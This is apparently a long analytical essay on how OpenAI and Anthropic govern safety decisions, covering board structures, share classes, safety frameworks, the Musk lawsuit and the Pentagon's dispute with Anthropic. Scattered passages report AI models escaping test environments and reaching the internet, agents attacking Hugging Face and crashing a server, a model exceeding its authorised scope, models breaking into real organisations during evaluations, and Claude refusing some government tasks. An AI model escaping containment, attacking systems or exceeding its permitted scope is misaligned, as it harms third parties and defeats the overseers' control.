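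| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds allow it | The Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying the Attorney General |
| The 2018 charter | The company publishes it | The text describes it as the company's principles but does not plainly require the company to follow them |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly on its mission every year | OpenAI writes the report |

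The memorandum is a contract, and the San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes about it. OpenAI cannot end it without the Attorney General's written consent. That makes it much stronger than a public pledge, but only the Attorney General can enforce it. He gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of the Foundation's special shares. The agreement gives him no veto, so to stop one of these changes he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

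The lack of a definition of a safety decision may matter most. Cutting a model's testing from six weeks to three is clearly a safety decision. Signing data centre contracts that the company can pay for only by launching on time looks like a business decision, in which directors may consider shareholders. Yet those contracts could leave the company almost unable to afford a later delay.

### Who sits on both boards

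The Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. *Transformer*'s *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's board members as largely deferential to Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and the restructuring agreement required a second such director within a year. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners critical of the company, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

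That leaves nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, replacing the company's directors takes six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano agreed, at least four of the other nine would have to vote against a board they sit on.

The campaigners also point to business ties, including a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. They say Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. A personal stake does not prove that a contract was bad. But the agreement lets the company's board decide which of its own members are independent, and Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two directors added in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

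The Foundation has a financial interest too. It is now the largest American charity, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that wealth is presumably OpenAI shares, so if a safety delay lowered their price by 10%, the Foundation would have nearly $17 billion less for its charitable work. It is therefore not a fully independent enforcer. The old nonprofit also stood to gain from OpenAI's success, but only after investors had received their maximum returns.

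OpenAI's safety committee does use its powers. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. He did not say when or why it had intervened. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays did little harm. If the delays did little harm, nobody yet knows what would happen if the committee blocked a model that the company's finances depended on.

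Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The coalition asks whether the committee knew about the security failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

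That attack shows that a rule about directors' motives may have little effect on daily work. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. That inference seems too strong to me, because people can be careless about safety without thinking of profit. The directors may not even have known there was a decision to make.

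### The mission and the coming listing

The removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to describe itself than of a change in its duties. The press reported the removal as OpenAI dropping safety from its mission, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects it to the restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording in the nonprofit's tax filings year by year and found that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence about benefiting all of humanity. But the legally binding mission is the one in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI agreed to keep, and the charter's one-sentence mission already lacked the word "safely" in 2018.

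OpenAI has neither repealed nor confirmed its promise to assist a safer rival. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work and does not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI might need to work with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, and the 2018 charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in September. Altman said this year that he expected to have a system he would call AGI inside the company by the end of 2026. If he is right, a careful rival a few months behind could easily have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, but OpenAI could still reply that the rival was not going to be first.

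OpenAI took its first formal step towards a stock market listing in June 2026, when it filed a confidential draft prospectus. It had not decided on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). By September, reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing need not end the Foundation's control, since the special shares can remain, but the critics want OpenAI to confirm that those shares and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive.

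### *Musk v. Altman*

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was asking a federal court to undo the for-profit structure. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping, and he wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, so he had a business interest in the outcome.

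The jury in Oakland heard three weeks of evidence, including hours of testimony about Altman's removal in 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said this testimony called Altman's integrity into question. Molo also questioned Brockman about his journal from OpenAI's early days, in which he had called the idea of creating a for-profit without Musk "morally bankrupt". Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla. Altman had earlier conceded fairly little about his dealings with the old board. In March 2024 he apologised for not handling a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", without admitting that he had misled anyone.

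On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to decide for herself. She accepted it at once and adopted it in a written order two days later. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors answered the question about timing first and so never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive, but it rested on Musk's delay in suing.

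The time limit for suing was three years. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. Deadlines like this favour gradual change, because a donor who sues over the first small step has little harm to show, and by the time the whole change is visible it may be too late to challenge how it began.

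Musk plans to appeal. The judge suggested that he would have difficulty, because when the time limit began to run is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The use of an advisory jury could still matter, because its verdict has "no standing" of its own with a higher court, according to the law professor Shari Diamond (quoted in Poritz, 2026, *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, Bloomberg Law).

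By August no appeal had formally begun. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on the case, explains that Musk's competition claims were still pending, so he could not normally appeal until the judge had dealt with them. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims, but she had not done so. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims.

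### Computing power and careless rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen unnamed people, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team never got close to 20%.

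OpenAI's wording also left room for dispute about how much computing power it owed. If it had 100 units in the first year and tripled that every year, it would use 4,000 units over four years. A fifth of the original 100, spread over the four years, would be 20 units, or 0.5% of the total. Twenty units every year would make 80, or 2%. A fifth of everything, which is how many people remembered the promise, would be 800, or 20%. OpenAI published neither its total nor the team's share, so outsiders could not check whether the team had received any of these amounts.

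The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

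This does not contradict the 2018 charter, which is about a careful rival rather than a careless one. OpenAI can reasonably argue that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, withholding it protects nobody. But the clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on the least careful company in the market, and a rival with a similar clause could respond by lowering its own. OpenAI must announce any such change, so outsiders would at least know about it, but OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions have been met.

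In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. OpenAI can be penalized under the California law for violating it. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models used inside the company. It also omits the instruction to stop development when a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. The broader commitments in the Preparedness Framework remain voluntary.

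### Which pauses a rule required

OpenAI slowed itself down several times in 2026, and a fair account has to count these decisions as carefully as the broken promises.

| What OpenAI did | Whether a known rule required it |
| --- | --- |
| Paused some training and testing of its Astra model in August, as the model approached the Critical level in cyber operations | Yes, but the rule was its own framework |
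| Paused frontier training in August, after models escaped their test environment | No, apparently a choice |
| Paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September | No, apparently a choice |
| Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly: the framework requires adequate safeguards, but OpenAI judges what is adequate |

According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), the August pause in frontier training also moved resources towards safety. The September pause followed another escape, in which an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI presented that pause as its own decision and said it put the company at a competitive disadvantage (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). In September, Reuters relayed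 a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No published account attributes any of these decisions to the Foundation's safety committee.

These choices are evidence of good character, because delay hurts a company in a close race. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had acted before anything went wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, the public was furious and California's attorney general opened an investigation in early September, so a chief executive who cared only about lawsuits might also have paused.

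Astra was a harder test of the framework. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such a model. At the start of September it classified Astra as Critical in cyber operations without having made the update, and within days it began releasing the model to selected customers. It did take precautions, including isolated testing, tighter network access and limits on who could use the model's full cyber abilities. The coalition complains that OpenAI was improvising these measures when the framework was supposed to set the standard in advance.

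By then, OpenAI also had fewer people to uphold the rule. According to the campaigners' report card, it had dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, the fourth safety team it had lost in about two years. On 18 August OpenAI promised new safeguards and a revised framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later, before publishing the revised framework.

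## Anthropic's independent trust, founder vote and changed promise to pause

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it oversees, so a safety delay can cost it billions. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, tried to avoid that problem by giving the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors to a trust whose members have no money in the company. They later dropped a promise to pause if safety fell behind, and then gave themselves a majority in nearly every other vote.

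### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and explained it as a response to externalities, the harms and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. A customer who dislikes the company's terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but a hospital that loses its records when a stranger uses an AI model to attack it had no contract with the company and no chance to ask for a safer product.

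Company law does little for the hospital, since even a public benefit corporation's directors answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder", with the power to replace directors and no interest in the profits. It intended the trustees to deal with rare, very high-stakes decisions, such as whether to test a model thoroughly when that would let a rival launch first, and not with ordinary business.

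Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search for people with "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based partly on the final prospectus, reports that they do so by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

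Notice tells the company who will be appointed but does not give it a veto. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic can use an exemption for a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

The short terms are also a weakness, because a trustee's colleagues could decline to renew a difficult trustee within a year. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve for 14 years, so a president cannot easily wait for a difficult one to leave. The company itself cannot decline to renew a trustee, so the risk is mostly to a trustee who dissents alone.

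The trustees' expertise has also changed. One of the first five was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees serving in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

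Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, said the trustees seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption but less so about losing control of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these can tell whether managers have followed a procedure, but they may have to rely on the managers' own staff to find out whether a model is dangerous.

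### A majority with an empty seat

The trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share, which has no economic value. The share lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of these directors was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, until they were a majority of the board. The trustees also receive advance notice of some major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's charter before the listing, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

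Anthropic had promised the trust a majority of the board by 2027. On 14 April 2026 it announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, and that directors appointed by the trust now outnumbered the rest. Outsiders had trouble working out which directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced the appointment of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February. Kingston thought at one point that the company must be counting Daniela Amodei as the trust's choice, while loops concluded by elimination that the trust's choice was Liddell.

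The trust's majority did not last long. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned on 22 May, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. As loops pointed out, the charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. On 7 October, more than four months later, the trust still had not filled the seat. For all that time it did not use its right to control the board, and nobody had to weaken a rule for this to happen.

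### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. The company listed on 19 November at $83 a share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and others | General matters, one vote a share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
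| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, always 50.1% | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the founder share, called Class F. Because the share's voting power is set as a percentage, Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting it. In the prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

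The founders have a respectable reason for wanting the founder vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and with one vote per share they would give away their influence along with their money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. After the pledged gifts, each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge considerably reduces their financial incentive to avoid a safety delay, but a delay that lowered the share price by 10% would still cost each of them about $400 million.

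Each founder has one vote on how to use the founder share, so four of the seven can direct it. That spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where The Straits Times notes that the recent listing concentrated it in Elon Musk. Spreading power helps more if the seven think independently. With an 80% chance each of judging a question correctly, a majority would be right about 97% of the time if their judgments were independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as one founder, if they always agreed. They have worked together for at least five years, they all left the same company, and two of them are siblings, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

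If the founders cannot reach a majority, they must generally split the founder share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A Class A vote of 60 to 40 would then decide the matter. Seven founders can deadlock only if someone abstains, but if an even number remain, they could tie without an abstention. Even in a deadlock, the founders would have some influence through their own Class A shares. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

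Investors without votes can still apply pressure through contracts. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google paid some of that money when it bought shares at the listing, and Zinner puts the remainder at $10 billion. Zinner rightly adds that a supplier with such rights has not necessarily used them. But a chief executive considering a long delay would know which payments depended on growth.

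### A contested release

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff find that a new model could help amateurs attack power grids. Fixing the problem would take ten weeks, but a rival is expected to launch a similar model in four. Dario Amodei decides to release the model now.

The trustees cannot overrule him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They may not hear about the dispute in time unless this release is one of the steps that require notice.

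The board can overrule Amodei. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree, they can stop the release by four votes to three, or dismiss him. If one of them sides with management, the release goes ahead by the same margin. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote could be three to three, and under the charter that applied before the listing, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. If that approval comes from someone outside the trust, the trustees freely choose only three of the seven directors.

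If the board approved the release, the trustees could replace their directors. Three of the four current trustees would presumably have to agree, and they would need candidates ready to serve. They left Kreps's seat empty for longer than the ten weeks the fix would take. Their power is more useful before the vote, because a director who expects to lose the seat may vote differently.

The founders cannot remove the trust's directors by an ordinary vote, but their 50.1% lets them choose who fills the other three seats. If four founders turned against Amodei, they could refuse to re-elect him as a director, though only the board could dismiss him as chief executive. Public shareholders would have no vote on the release. They could sell their shares or sue the directors, but directors of public benefit corporations usually win such suits.

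If Amodei instead wanted to wait the ten weeks, the structure would protect him very well from furious investors. They could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes, and the trustees would have no financial reason to side with them. The structure gives the public much less protection from an incautious chief executive, because four directors would have to act together and quickly to stop him, using information that mostly comes from his own staff.

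### When the stewards leave

The prospectus appeals directly to character when it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the founders can offer some evidence for this. They are all still at the company, they have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and they designed a trust that can remove their chief executive through its directors. But the argument applies only to these seven people, who will not run the company forever.

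Anthropic planned for the founders' departure. Lichtenberg reports that the founder share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Antropico*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. On Lichtenberg's wording, three founders could keep the share in force indefinitely, and any two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Power now held by seven people could therefore pass to two without a rule change.

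After the founder share ends, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace it all in one year. If the Class T share still exists, the trust will keep its majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. It would then do so without the people whose character the company cited, and its trustees would be several generations removed from those the board first sought.

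The company also names forces that could change the founders while they are still there. According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the prospectus lists competitive pressure, the loss of senior people and very fast growth as things that could pull Anthropic away from its mission. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, mainly to avoid lawsuits, so the list doesn't mean Anthropic expects this to happen. It still fits awkwardly with the claim about stewards. The company is already growing very fast. Nine-month revenue in 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), compared with $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

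### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but that a "failsafe" would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without their consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely design such things correctly the first time. Fortune (2026) reported in June, on the day Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the arrangement.

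Critics objected that the company had not published the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from before the trust had its majority, argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The title goes too far, because an override that needs a very large majority is hard to use, and the trust can elect directors in the meantime. But outsiders could not judge how hard the override was to use without knowing the thresholds.

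loops went through the charter in October and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October. Nor was a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint. loops thought the listing might lead Anthropic to publish both.

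The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders, enforce it. Critics suspected that this gave them a way to control the trustees, but that suspicion now looks weaker. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports an independent person's view that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trust breaks its own rules, though the author had not verified this. Even if that view is right, the people who can enforce the agreement are the ones the trust is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's agreement with California at least gives an elected official the right to sue.

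After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the new share classes let the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover page says only that employees' Class E shares can vote on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, and employees might refuse it if the founders had abandoned the mission.

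How well that lock would hold depends on why the founders wanted to overrule the trust. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive over a release that would have raised the value of employees' shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff sided with him. Anthropic's employees may be more devoted to safety, but the company would be asking them to protect the trust when they had the most money to lose by doing so.

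### The promise to pause

Directors could judge Anthropic's managers against its written safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. If models became more capable before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful ones until they were, regardless of what competitors were doing.

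Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more information about its plans but do not by themselves stop anything.

Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace. It has been consistent about this. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if no other company does, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes. Stopping while a reckless rival finishes first could make the world more dangerous, and a company that no longer believed in its promise was right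 to withdraw it openly.

But a pause uses up the lead that the new condition requires. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and regards anything over three months as a significant lead. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, it can pause for three months before the condition lapses. If the safeguards take five months to build, the company may resume training with them unfinished, whereas the old promise would have kept it paused until they were ready. The Mythos delay apparently used up much of Anthropic's lead, which suggests that the condition could easily lapse before safeguards are finished.

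The condition also leaves a lot to judgement. Companies keep their best models private for months, so Anthropic can only estimate how far ahead it is. Managers who want to continue will find it easy to believe that a rival is close. OpenAI's framework also ties some safeguards to what competitors do, so the two companies could lower their standards together while each followed its own policy.

Anthropic amended its promise, which is the most visible of the four ways rules erode. It deserves some credit for changing the rule openly, because it could have kept the promise on paper and interpreted "safeguards" more loosely each year. But it still removed the rule when keeping it had become expensive. In 2023 Anthropic was small and gave up very little by promising to pause. By February 2026 it was growing so fast that a long pause could have lost it billions in revenue and its place among the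 leaders. A critic who predicted in 2023 that the promise would last only until it mattered could be right, and so could an admirer who answers that the competition had really changed.

We can learn little about the trust from this episode, because the new policy took effect seven weeks before Anthropic announced that the trust's directors were a majority. A better test would be a proposal by managers to weaken another safeguard while all four of the trust's directors were in office.

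### What the 2026 pauses are evidence of

Six months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. On 31 August it announced that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for completing them. Anthropic also halted training of a flagship model for more than a month.

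Admirers can fairly say that Anthropic chose to make the pauses it announced in August, since its rules no longer required them. However, a month earlier it had disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Like OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's came after something had gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence of character.

A pause of this kind has three possible explanations. The leaders may have cared about the danger enough to pause even if it hurt the company. They may have been protecting the company's reputation, especially as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Or they may have had no choice, because engineers can't easily repair a leaking test environment while models are still using it. If so, the pause is not evidence of the leaders' character or of their concern for reputation.

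An observer who at first thinks the three equally likely should ask how likely the pause would be under each. The probabilities below are invented. The middle column is for a pause that a company announces after a public incident. The last column is for a costly pause before any incident, which few companies of any kind would make.

| Explanation | Chance of pausing after an incident | Chance of a costly pause before one |
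| --- | --- | --- |
| Character | 90% | 50% |
| Reputation | 80% | 10% |
| Necessary repairs | 70% | 5% |

After seeing the first kind of pause, the observer should raise the probability of character from 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or about 38%. After the second kind, the probability should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05), or about 77%. Almost any company would stop after its own models had broken into other people's computers, so Anthropic's pause hardly distinguishes it from a company that cared only about its image.

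The delay of the Mythos models looks more like the second kind, but the estimate of what it cost comes from Amodei, and calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power. The delay is still better evidence of character than the summer pauses, though weaker than the 77% in the example would suggest. Anthropic's refusal of the US military's contract terms may be better evidence still, because the government punished the company for it.

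All of these pauses also happened while Anthropic could afford them. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due over the following 12 months. But its commitments totaled about $895 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, and it will need years of rapid growth to pay them. If a model proves dangerous when those bills are due, a long pause could leave the company unable to pay for computers it has already ordered. Outsiders would learn far more about its leaders from their response then than from several weeks without some training environments.

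## Political pressure on AI companies and on AI law

Investors can make a safety rule expensive to keep, but a government can go further and punish a company for keeping it. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to do this to Anthropic in 2026. Companies and politicians can also use political pressure to weaken or delay a law that binds everyone. A company may want to resist pressure to drop its own rules, but it often benefits when the law is weakened or delayed.

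### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

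In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to use Claude more widely. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that can lawfully buy location records from a data broker might use AI to work out in detail where millions of people go. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

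On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

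Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. But the next day, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

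The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so losing it would not have hurt much. The boycott was far more dangerous. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep technology it considers compromised out of sensitive systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

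| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

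In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In the memo, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot observe, change or shut down a model once the military has it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

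The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

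The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law applied in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. Lin's finding that Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery also leaves open the D.C. Circuit majority's fear that the company might train a restriction into the next model before delivering it. But Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the government's record did not explain why those tests would miss such a restriction. The record in her case included refusals by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

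Trump nominated both judges in the majority, Joe Biden nominated Lin, and George H. W. Bush nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. Henderson objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress was worried about foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

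On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the military and its contractors cannot use Claude in defence work, but other agencies can use it.

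### Who should decide how the military uses AI

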